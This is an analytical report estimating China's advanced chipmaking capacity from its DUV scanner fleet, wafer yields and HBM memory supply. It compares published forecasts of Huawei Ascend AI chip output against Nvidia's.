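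Subsidies can cover the cost of a failed die, but they can't recover the scanner time used to make it. SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it has little room to make up for failures by starting more wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe this limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Government money can pay for more factories, but those take years to build and equip. Better yield adds output without using more scanner time. If SMIC raised its yield on 910C dies from 20% to 30%, it would get 50% more good dies from the same wafers.

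## From scanners to wafers per month

SMIC's factories are nearly full, and Liang and Li count 15 Chinese chip companies competing for its 7nm lines. Yet China owns several hundred scanners that can print 7nm chips. A short formula gives the number of 7nm wafers those scanners could carry:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per year × fraction achieved ÷ immersion passes per wafer

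The fraction achieved is a scanner's actual output as a share of its theoretical maximum. For the whole fleet, the formula gives at least ten times as many wafers as analysts think Chinese factories can start.

### How well each term is known

Scanner speed is the most certain number. When ASML (2015) first shipped the NXT:1980Di, it rated the machine at 275 wafers an hour, up from the previous 250. De Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) explain in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* that ASML raised the speed because multi-patterning requires more immersion exposures. The later 1980Fi reaches 330. China's few NXT:2050i machines run at 295, and the NXT:1950i of 2010 at only 175, according to Raaijmakers (2021). Nobody has published how many of China's 270 or so 1980i-family scanners are Di and how many are Fi, so their average speed could be anywhere from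 275 to 330. These ratings assume a standard job. A layer that needs more light, or more alignment measurements before exposure, takes longer.

A year has 8,760 hours. ASML reports a worldwide uptime above 97% for the 1980Di, so downtime removes less than 3% of those hours. Uptime also counts hours when a scanner is available but has no wafer to print. ASML's service package for the 1980Di schedules routine maintenance during idle time, which suggests that the company expects scanners to be idle at times.

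The fraction of this ceiling that Chinese factories achieve is harder to pin down, and none of them publishes it. ASML's best figure, a little over 6,000 wafers in a day, is about 76% of the theoretical output of a machine rated at 330 an hour. The average over a year must be lower, because scanners wait for wafers from earlier steps, print test wafers, and repeat misaligned exposures. Multi-patterning adds to the waiting when a wafer has to return to the scanner that printed its previous exposure. Chinese factories may also lose more time to breakdowns because foreign suppliers are reluctant to service their machines. Half the ceiling is a reasonable working assumption, but 30% or 70% would not be surprising.

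The calculations below assume 50 immersion passes per wafer, because the evidence supports 40 to 60 for a 7nm-class process without EUV. SMIC's denser N+3 process needs more, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

### What one scanner can carry

At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner running nonstop would make 275 × 8,760, or about 2.4 million, passes a year. At half that rate, it would make 1.2 million. If each wafer needs 50 passes, that is enough for 24,000 wafers a year, or 2,000 a month, so 20 scanners would process 40,000 wafers a month.

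The table shows how much one scanner's monthly output changes with the two uncertain terms. A denser process might need roughly 80 passes.

| Fraction of ceiling achieved | 40 passes | 50 passes | 60 passes | 80 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,300 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 3,800 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |

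If every machine were a 1980Fi, the figures would be 20% higher. The plausible range for 7nm is about 1,000 to 3,800 wafers a month per scanner, leaving out the top row, which no factory reaches, and the last column. The gap between the published estimates is much wider, so these two terms can't be the main explanation.

### Testing the estimates that start from scanners

Fedasiuk and Torres made the boldest published estimate of this kind. They calculated that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7nm-class wafer starts, presumably per year. They don't show how they got from scanners to wafers, but their inputs give about 217 million passes a year, or 2.4 million per scanner.

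| Assumptions for the 90 scanners | Wafers per year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling, 40 passes | 5.4 million | 450,000 |
| Full ceiling, 80 passes | 2.7 million | 225,000 |
| Half the ceiling, 50 passes | 2.2 million | 180,000 |
| Half the ceiling, 80 passes | 1.4 million | 113,000 |
| Half the ceiling, 50 passes, a quarter of the scanners on 7nm | 0.5 million | 45,000 |

So "several million" requires scanners to run at or near their theoretical maximum all year. Some of the estimate's other inputs err toward understating output. The speed comes from ASML's 2015 announcement of the 1980Di, although they say most of the machines were the faster 1980Fi. The figure of more than 80 lithography steps is the Gartner analyst's 2016 forecast, which covered every type of scanner, not only immersion machines.

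Fedasiuk and Torres add that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The forecast of 80 passes already includes these extra exposures, because it assumed a process without EUV. Adding them again would give 92 to 116 passes, and even 116 would leave a ceiling of 1.9 million wafers a year. Their remark that the estimate holds "even assuming terrible yield rates" is irrelevant here, because low yield reduces the number of working dies, not the number of wafers a factory starts.

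With more realistic inputs, the estimate falls to around two million wafers a year, which is still very large. Its main weakness is the assumption that all 90 scanners would print 7nm logic in factories that had everything else they needed. ASML could not legally send the 1980i machines among them to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's 7nm factories, and many must have gone to makers of memory and older chips.

Fedasiuk and Torres make a more modest claim, which is easier to defend, that China's fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. At 80 dies of the 910C's size per wafer and a 20% yield, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, or 8,300 a month. About four scanners could handle that volume. Even if the true number were three times higher, the target would occupy only about a dozen machines, so we can infer very little from the number of scanners about whether Huawei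 will meet it.

Brown and Khan, whose CTS study is the source of the count of 343 scanners, think one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalents a year in a Chinese factory with enough supporting equipment, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The formula gives a similar figure with cautious inputs. At half its throughput ceiling and 60 passes per wafer, a scanner can process 20,000 wafers a year. With the low yields that CSIS reported for early 2025, each wafer provides dies for about seven 910Cs, of which three-quarters survive packaging, so the annual output is about 105,000 chips. At 50 passes it is about 126,000, and with the lower defect density that Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 it is closer to 290,000.

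Multiplying Brown and Khan's figure of 100,000 chips a year per scanner by China's 270 scanners of this family gives 27 million chips a year, more than 30 times Huawei's reported shipments of about 800,000 in 2025. So their figure is better read as the output gained by adding one scanner to a factory with spare capacity in all its other equipment. A factory whose etching machines are already running at capacity would gain nothing from another scanner.

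### What analysts think the factories can start

Other estimates start from the factories. In October 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's N+2 process was approaching 20,000 wafers a month. In early 2025, CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 7nm capacity of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast a total of 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this forecast conservative.

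In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure for Chinese output of 7nm- and 5nm-class chips, below 20,000 wafers a month, and said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) adds a target of another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites these figures alongside an estimate from the bank UBS that all Chinese capacity at 28nm and below is 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

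The last column of the table shows how many scanners each figure would need at 2,000 wafers a month per machine.

| Source | Date | What the figure describes | Wafers per month | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | October 2023 | SMIC's N+2 capacity | approaching 20,000 | up to 10 |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | SMIC's 7nm target for end-2025 | 50,000 | 25 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC at 7nm and below, end-2025 | 45,000 | 23 |
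| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | The same, 2026 | 60,000 | 30 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | The same, 2027 | 80,000 | 40 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters | February 2026 | Chinese advanced output at the time | under 20,000 | under 10 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters | February 2026 | Target for 2027–28 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters | February 2026 | Additional capacity by 2030 | 500,000 | 250 |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | February 2026 | All Chinese capacity at 28nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 15–25 if all were 7nm |

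SemiAnalysis's and Nikkei's figures differ by more than a factor of two for almost the same date. SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, meaning what the lines could start if fully loaded, while Nikkei reports output, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its most sought-after lines are unlikely to have been half empty a few months earlier.

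More likely, SMIC missed the forecast. SemiAnalysis made its prediction for the end of 2025 in September, and installing a production line takes time. But if Nikkei and the 2023 figure are both right, SMIC added no advanced capacity in more than two years, despite record purchases of equipment. One of the three numbers must be wrong. A range of 20,000 to 50,000 wafers per month at the beginning of 2026 covers them all, and the public evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

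UBS's estimate supports the lower end. Tom's Hardware points out that it implies considerably fewer than 50,000 wafers at 7nm, since 28nm chips must make up part of the total. But the estimate is surprisingly low for a country with 343 immersion scanners. SMIC alone expects to add about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes, measured in 300 mm wafers.

Huawei's own factories are another uncertainty. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's by 2026. Nikkei reported only in February 2026 that Huawei-linked companies such as PXW and Dongguan Guangmao were building pilot lines and development capacity for processes finer than 10nm. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. That description doesn't rule out a factory that serves only Huawei, but nobody has reported large-scale 7nm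 production at one.

SemiAnalysis also mistakenly writes that "at most" 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". Only 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers would yield 1.6 million even if every die worked. At an 18% yield, they would produce about 290,000 working dies a month, or 3.5 million a year. The claim would make sense if "per month" were changed to "per year".

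### Why the scanners could carry so much more

China's 298 scanners of the 1980i family or better could support about 600,000 7nm wafers a month, if each supports 2,000. That is 10 times SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 and at least 30 times Nikkei's figure for current output. The estimate leaves out the 45 older machines, some of which align exposures too poorly for the hardest layers. Raaijmakers gives the overlay error of the NXT:1950i as 3 nm, compared with 1 nm for the NXT:2050i.

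Most of the 343 scanners are outside SMIC's advanced lines. At half the ceiling, CXMT would need 35 to 70 of them for its DRAM, and SMIC's advanced lines need about 30 at SemiAnalysis's 2026 level. That leaves more than 240 for YMTC, makers of older logic chips, laboratories and storage.

Those machines are probably not all busy. A 28nm wafer needs far fewer immersion passes than a 7nm one. If it needed 15, which is only a guess, one scanner at half its ceiling could support 6,700 wafers a month, and 240 scanners could support 1.6 million. Published capacity estimates are all far lower. Some of the gap exists because even a factory with modest output needs several scanners, so that one breakdown doesn't stop the line. The rest suggests that many scanners run well below half their ceiling or are not yet in use.

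SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment. As a result, he said, "the procured equipment may not be able to form production lines this year". He didn't say which equipment he meant. Scanners are an obvious candidate, since chipmakers had strong reasons to buy them early, but other restricted tools would also fit his description.

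### Other equipment as the limit

A production line is only as fast as its slowest group of machines. If a factory has enough scanners for 60,000 wafers a month, enough etching machines for 35,000 and enough inspection machines for 25,000, it can start only 25,000 wafers a month, and buying more scanners would not raise that number.

Making 7nm chips without EUV shifts the bottleneck away from lithography, because spacer patterning reduces the number of exposures but adds deposition and etching steps. A line equipped for 28nm may therefore have plenty of scanners for 7nm, but it will run short of etchers, deposition chambers and measuring tools. American-made tools of this kind eased SMIC's earlier 7nm bottleneck, according to CSIS's sources.

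Chinese firms still get many of these machines despite the US restrictions. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, and that American companies supplied over half of the equipment. One route they describe is production abroad. The American toolmaker Lam Research could not export a certain etching chamber to China from its US factories at the time, but it could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese customer from its Malaysian factory, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

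Chinese companies also benefit because governments don't act at the same time. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from its equipment rules, and SemiAnalysis says Japan and the Netherlands often follow with their own rules about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies can place rush orders for years' worth of tools.

In the longer term, Chinese toolmakers could remove some of these bottlenecks. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take over much of the Chinese market for simpler etching machines regardless of US policy. They report that Chinese factories install domestic tools beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic supplier can calibrate its machine against the foreign one's results. This supports Brown's assumption that lithography will be the last tool China masters. More specialised machines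 have fewer possible suppliers, and Chinese substitutes for them will take longer.

Clean rooms and engineers also limit output. Scanners need a clean room, which has filtered air and tightly controlled temperature, and a large one takes years to build. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei's network is building very large clean rooms, which suggests that space was short before. Engineers are harder to add. Huawei's new factories can use what SMIC has learned about 7nm production, but SMIC's engineers can't work in both companies' factories at once.

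### Scanners in the wrong building

Some of the gap is legal and geographical. A scanner at an older-chip factory adds to 7nm output only if the company moves it, converts the line around it, or brings the wafers to it. SMIC may already be able to bring wafers to such scanners. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala identified two SMIC factories connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The US lists one of the buildings, which makes advanced chips. The other officially runs only older processes and can import equipment more freely.

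The bridge lets engineers run the two buildings as a single factory, so scanners in the unlisted one could handle some of the 7nm passes. Any estimate based only on the listed factory's tools would then be too low. But the only evidence is the bridge itself, and nobody has shown which wafers cross it. Chipmakers elsewhere also link neighbouring buildings for ordinary reasons, such as sharing spare capacity when a machine fails.

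If the bridge carries no 7nm wafers, a shortage of scanners could limit output at SMIC's restricted factories even while the country has plenty. SN1 and SN2 would need about 23 scanners to make 45,000 wafers a month, drawn from a pool of at most 164 that they shared with the rest of the industry. SMIC probably secured enough for that, but it would need 40 to meet SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast, and more if N+3 takes up a large share of capacity.

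### Which estimate answers which question

The factory estimates, which range from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, are the right starting point for working out how many AI chips China can make in 2026. In principle, they already account for missing equipment, but they cover phone processors as well as AI chips. SemiAnalysis, for example, expected Ascend dies to take at most 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month.

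Brown and Khan's figure is useful to a Dutch official deciding on an export licence because it gives an upper bound on the value of one more machine. The official would still have to judge whether the buyer has the other equipment needed to use it, and whether a scanner bought for a 28nm line would free another scanner for 7nm production.

The scanner ceiling is useful for planning several years ahead. It shows what China could produce if its companies solved every other problem and the government prioritized AI chips over memory and chips for cars and phones. Reaching the full 600,000 wafers a month would mean shutting down most of the country's modern chip production, so the ceiling is not a forecast. But moving 20 scanners to 7nm would add as many as 40,000 wafers a month, enough to double SMIC's advanced capacity on most estimates.

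Reaching Nikkei's reported target of 100,000 wafers a month would take about 50 scanners, fewer than the 89 that Chinese companies received in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project argues that, until China can make good enough DUV machines itself, it can expand 7nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. That claim looks too strong for this target, because the scanners are already in the country. SMIC's other constraints look more serious. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 would mean adding 80,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity, twice what SMIC expects to add in 2026 across all its processes.

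Meeting the 2030 target would mean another 500,000 wafers a month, which would take about 250 more scanners. The total of 300 would match China's entire stock of 1980i and better machines. The true number would be higher because the plan includes 5nm-class chips, which need more passes. China could reach that level only by importing many more scanners, building its own, or no longer making most of its other chips. The AI Futures Project is right that scanners would limit output at that scale. Chinese firms appear to have been importing fewer of them since early 2026.

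## From wafers to finished AI chips

If SMIC had met its target of 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025 and used every wafer for Huawei's Ascend 910C dies, one month's production would have been as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies of 665 mm² | 50,000 wafers × 80 | 4,000,000 |
| Working dies | × 20% yield | 800,000 |
| Packages, at two dies each | ÷ 2 | 400,000 |
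| Packages that survive assembly | × 75% | 300,000 |

That would be 3.6 million chips a year. Zafar's figure of 400,000 a month leaves out packaging failures. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, less than three months' output at 3.6 million a year, and many contained dies made in Taiwan. SMIC probably missed its target, which explains part of the gap. SMIC also has other customers for its wafers, and Huawei has been short of memory.

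### What Huawei has produced

SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. It made the 2025 estimate in September of that year, so part of it was a forecast. It considered another figure circulating at the time, 200,000, far too low. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported plan for one model, the 950PR. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, July 2026) describes Huawei as close to making advanced AI chips "by the millions". That is about right for the number of chips but overstates their computing power.

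Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The Ascend 950 comes to about half an H100. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, and its totals imply that each 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100. The older 910C scores higher partly because it contains 1,330 mm² of logic silicon, against 800 mm² in the 950. By this measure, Huawei's computing output will grow by only about 50% in 2026, although the number of chips will nearly double.

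The 1.5 million Ascends have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. Nvidia ships about four times as many chips, and its average chip has six to seven times the computing power. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and its customers get closer to the rated speed.

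### The dies that TSMC made

US rules barred TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies obtained this way, while CSIS's government sources put the number at more than 2 million.

Both numbers are large compared with what Huawei shipped. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed in assembly, Huawei used about 2.6 million dies to make them. TSMC's dies could have covered all of those Ascends without any from SMIC by SemiAnalysis's count, or about three-quarters of them by CSIS's.

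SMIC did make Ascend dies in this period. SemiAnalysis expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which was more than Huawei had memory for. If that was right, Huawei may have started 2026 with a stock of unused SMIC dies. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of the Ascends sold in 2024 and 2025 contain Chinese dies, so those sales are poor evidence of what SMIC can make with its scanners. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, so sales in 2026 and 2027 should be better evidence.

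### Phone chips and other customers

Huawei also needs SMIC's advanced wafers for its phones. The company says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin processors since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). A wafer gives about 320 working Kirin-sized chips at a 70% yield and 230 at 50%. Those devices took roughly 310,000 to 430,000 wafers over 38 months, or 8,000 to 11,000 a month. If China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, as Nikkei reported, phones were using about half of them.

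Huawei's newest Kirin phone chip, the 9050, stacks part of its circuitry in two layers, a design Huawei calls LogicFolding. This makes each chip faster but uses more silicon, so phones may take up more of SMIC's capacity even if phone sales do not grow.

SemiAnalysis argues that Huawei has no strategic reason to make so many phone chips. Xiaomi and Oppo can still have theirs made by TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if SMIC used those wafers for Ascend chips instead. That is true for China, but Huawei would be giving up a phone business it only recently rebuilt. SemiAnalysis also believes Huawei gets its network switch chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If Huawei lost that route, it would need SMIC to make those chips too.

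Other Chinese designers, chiefly Cambricon, want the same wafers and memory. Cambricon's AI chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM that CXMT makes in 2026, and that this share falls to 65% by 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others expand.

### The memory stockpile

A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte (GB) stacks of HBM. Chinese firms could not make HBM in quantity, so they bought it abroad, mostly from Samsung, which had struggled to sell its version to Western makers of AI chips. On 2 December 2024 the US announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Officials and the press had signalled the rule for months.

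SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of US export controls on HBM and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks each, those seven million could equip 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM much as they had rushed to buy scanners after the Dutch announcement of March 2023. ASML needs many months to build and deliver a scanner, so buyers gained most from generous licensing and long delays before the controls took effect. A memory maker can ship HBM from its warehouse, so four weeks was enough to build a stockpile. A scanner prints chips for years, but each HBM stack goes into a single package and is lost if that package fails.

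Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million GB. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If a fifth of packages failed, these chips used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

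Smuggled memory adds to this, but nobody has a good count. Epoch AI's estimate, which it calls highly speculative, is enough memory for about 150,000 more 910Cs. It treated unusual revenue growth at two Samsung distributors as illicit HBM sales at $15 per GB. SemiAnalysis, which had publicised the distributors' sales, believed by September 2025 that this channel had closed, though others might exist. Chinese chipmakers have come to depend on the grey market since the controls and typically pay several times the price abroad, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

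### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

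Half the chips contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones. It moves data at 1.6 terabytes (TB) per second, half the 910C's speed and well below the 950DT's 4 TB per second. SemiAnalysis warned in 2025 that such memory would not suit leading language models. Huawei works around this by selling the 950PR only for the first stage of answering a question, when a chatbot processes the whole text at once and depends mainly on arithmetic speed. It keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage, when the chatbot writes the answer piece by piece and has to reread its memory for each piece.

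The 950PR also explains most of the apparent disagreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that.

Both may have been too optimistic about CXMT. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's version of HBM3E, a generation that SK Hynix and Samsung already sell, was reportedly in an early trial run. Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026) puts its yield at 20–30%. The Russian technology site CNews, relaying Reuters, puts SK Hynix's yield at about 70% and says CXMT's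 product performs more like the older HBM3. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it, so it may have an undisclosed supplier. If the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM arrive late, Epoch AI's total falls to about 1.26 million.

### Why China cannot simply print more HBM

Scanners are not the obstacle to HBM production. If a DRAM wafer needs 10 to 20 immersion passes, one 1980i scanner running at half its maximum throughput can process 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. At that rate, 10 to 20 scanners could handle 100,000 wafers a month.

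The difficulty comes after printing, when the manufacturer has to etch vertical holes through each die, fill them with metal, thin the dies and bond them on top of one another. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has an 85% chance of working, only 27% of the stacks work, a yield in the range reported for CXMT. Matching SK Hynix's 70% yield would require about 96% per layer.

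CXMT can buy much of the equipment. SemiAnalysis reports that it stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to join the US Entity List, and that Japanese suppliers could still sell it advanced machines for making the vertical holes. But CXMT has a strong financial reason to move slowly on HBM. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that the company made a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026, and moving wafers to HBM at a 20–30% yield would mean giving up that profit. Tom's Hardware notes that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, which fits that incentive, though Beijing may have different priorities.

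### Is memory really the tightest limit in 2026?

SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had unlimited HBM. At the 20% yield reported by CSIS, that would take about 52,000 wafers a month, even before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis forecast SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, so little would be left for phone chips. The 5 million figure is therefore a high upper bound on logic output.

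A better test is how many wafers the 2026 chips require. Epoch AI's mix for that year includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Making them would take about 5,000 wafers a month at the defect density that CSIS's figures imply for N+2, if a quarter of packages fail. But SMIC makes the 950 on the newer N+3 process, and if N+3 has twice the defect density of N+2, the chips would take about 13,000. Phone chips add 8,000 to 11,000, for a total of 13,000 to 24,000 wafers a month, against an estimated capacity of 20,000 to 50,000.

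Memory is clearly the limit if SMIC's capacity is near the top of its range. If Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is right and N+3 yields are poor, logic wafers are about as scarce as HBM. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks are evidence for the memory explanation, because it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls and did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC. But that was more than a year ago, when Huawei still had TSMC's dies.

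Huawei's reported goal for 2026 also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.07 million 950s. The 1.6 million logic dies that Fedasiuk and Torres cite would make 800,000 packages before any packaging losses. Either Huawei has raised the target or Epoch AI's median is too high.

### When logic wafers could become the limit again

More Chinese HBM would shift the constraint back towards SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, mostly because its chips improve faster. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, it would be about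 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's next chips work against this shift because they use more memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has brought the training version of the Ascend 960, which has 288 GB of memory, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI thinks the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have only 96 GB. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT, as Huawei's roadmap suggests, it does a third less arithmetic per gigabyte. An earlier launch gives buyers a better chip, but while HBM is scarce it may not raise Huawei's total computing output.

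Making chips without HBM would shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafer supply faster. CXMT already makes phone memory in large volumes, so each additional 950PR mainly requires more working dies from SMIC. Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer supply could also become the bottleneck if Huawei pairs more silicon with each gigabyte of HBM.

Wafers look much more likely to run short by 2030. In a deliberately optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts estimate, and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI assumed that every chip would be an Ascend 980 with 384 GB of memory and the speed of about four H100s. Huawei's published plan for the 980 has the same memory and about 10% less speed, according to figures in the business magazine Inc.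 Russia.

That case requires 3 to 4.5 million chips. A 980 would be about eight times as fast as a 950, but SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser. If speed rises in proportion to transistor count, each 980 needs nearly seven times as much logic silicon as a 950, or about 5,300 mm². SMIC would have to start roughly 55,000 to 130,000 wafers a month for Ascend alone, depending on whether its defect density is closer to 0.14 or 0.26 per cm². Better circuit design would reduce this number, and worse yield would raise it.

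Nikkei reported a target of 100,000 wafers a month for all advanced Chinese output by 2027 or 2028, so Ascend chips could take up most of it. Scanners would still not be the limit, because even 130,000 wafers a month would occupy about 65 machines at 2,000 wafers a month each, or perhaps 100 if the denser process needs many more passes.

### What continued scanner imports would allow

Brown and Khan of CTS instead estimate how many AI chips China's scanners could support in the long run if nothing else limited production. Brown described the results to ChinaTalk.

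| Projection | Limit modelled | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Chinese HBM | No stockpiled or smuggled HBM; Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output | About 1% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Chinese HBM | 2 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% for HBM | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| Brown and Khan, existing scanners, to 2035 | Scanners | Every scanner in advanced factories, all capacity on AI chips | About a tenth of US output |
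| Brown and Khan, continued imports, about ten years | Scanners | About 90 more scanners a year; US growth slows; China prioritises AI | Near parity possible |

Epoch AI's 2028 figure is a forecast of Huawei's output under its stated memory supply. Brown and Khan give ceilings for the whole country, so actual output would be much lower.

The most AI computing China's existing scanners could support, as a share of US output, depends heavily on American growth. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Brown and Khan's study gives a figure of 100,000 910C-equivalents a year per scanner. At that rate, the 298 machines of the 1980i class or better could in principle support about 30 million chips a year, equivalent to some 24 million H100s. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's maximum would fall to a tenth of American output only once that output reached about 240 million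 H100-equivalents a year, which would happen around 2030 if Nvidia kept growing at the rate Epoch AI expects until 2028. Brown and Khan's full model may also set aside some scanners for memory, which would lower the Chinese figure.

China would reach parity only if several things went in its favor. Adding ninety scanners a year for ten years would bring its total to about 1,200, four times the present number, which on its own would raise its output from a tenth of America's to four-tenths. The rest would have to come from slower American growth or more output per scanner. Brown says he is not guaranteeing that China would catch up, and argues that the size of the American lead matters more than when China might overtake it. If imports stay as low as they seem to have been since early 2026, the third row is the better guide, at least until China can build its own immersion scanners in quantity.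 The AI Futures Project takes the mid-2030s as its starting point for that.

By Epoch AI's figures, even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

### What this means for Chinese AI developers

Chinese AI companies can't buy as many chips as they want from either China or the United States. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China but that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet even domestic demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Nvidia had begun shipping its H200 to China, but those shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

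Prices have risen accordingly. The Standard reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September 2026, 20–50% more than two months earlier and nearly twice what Epoch AI had assumed for the chip. The price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 over the year.

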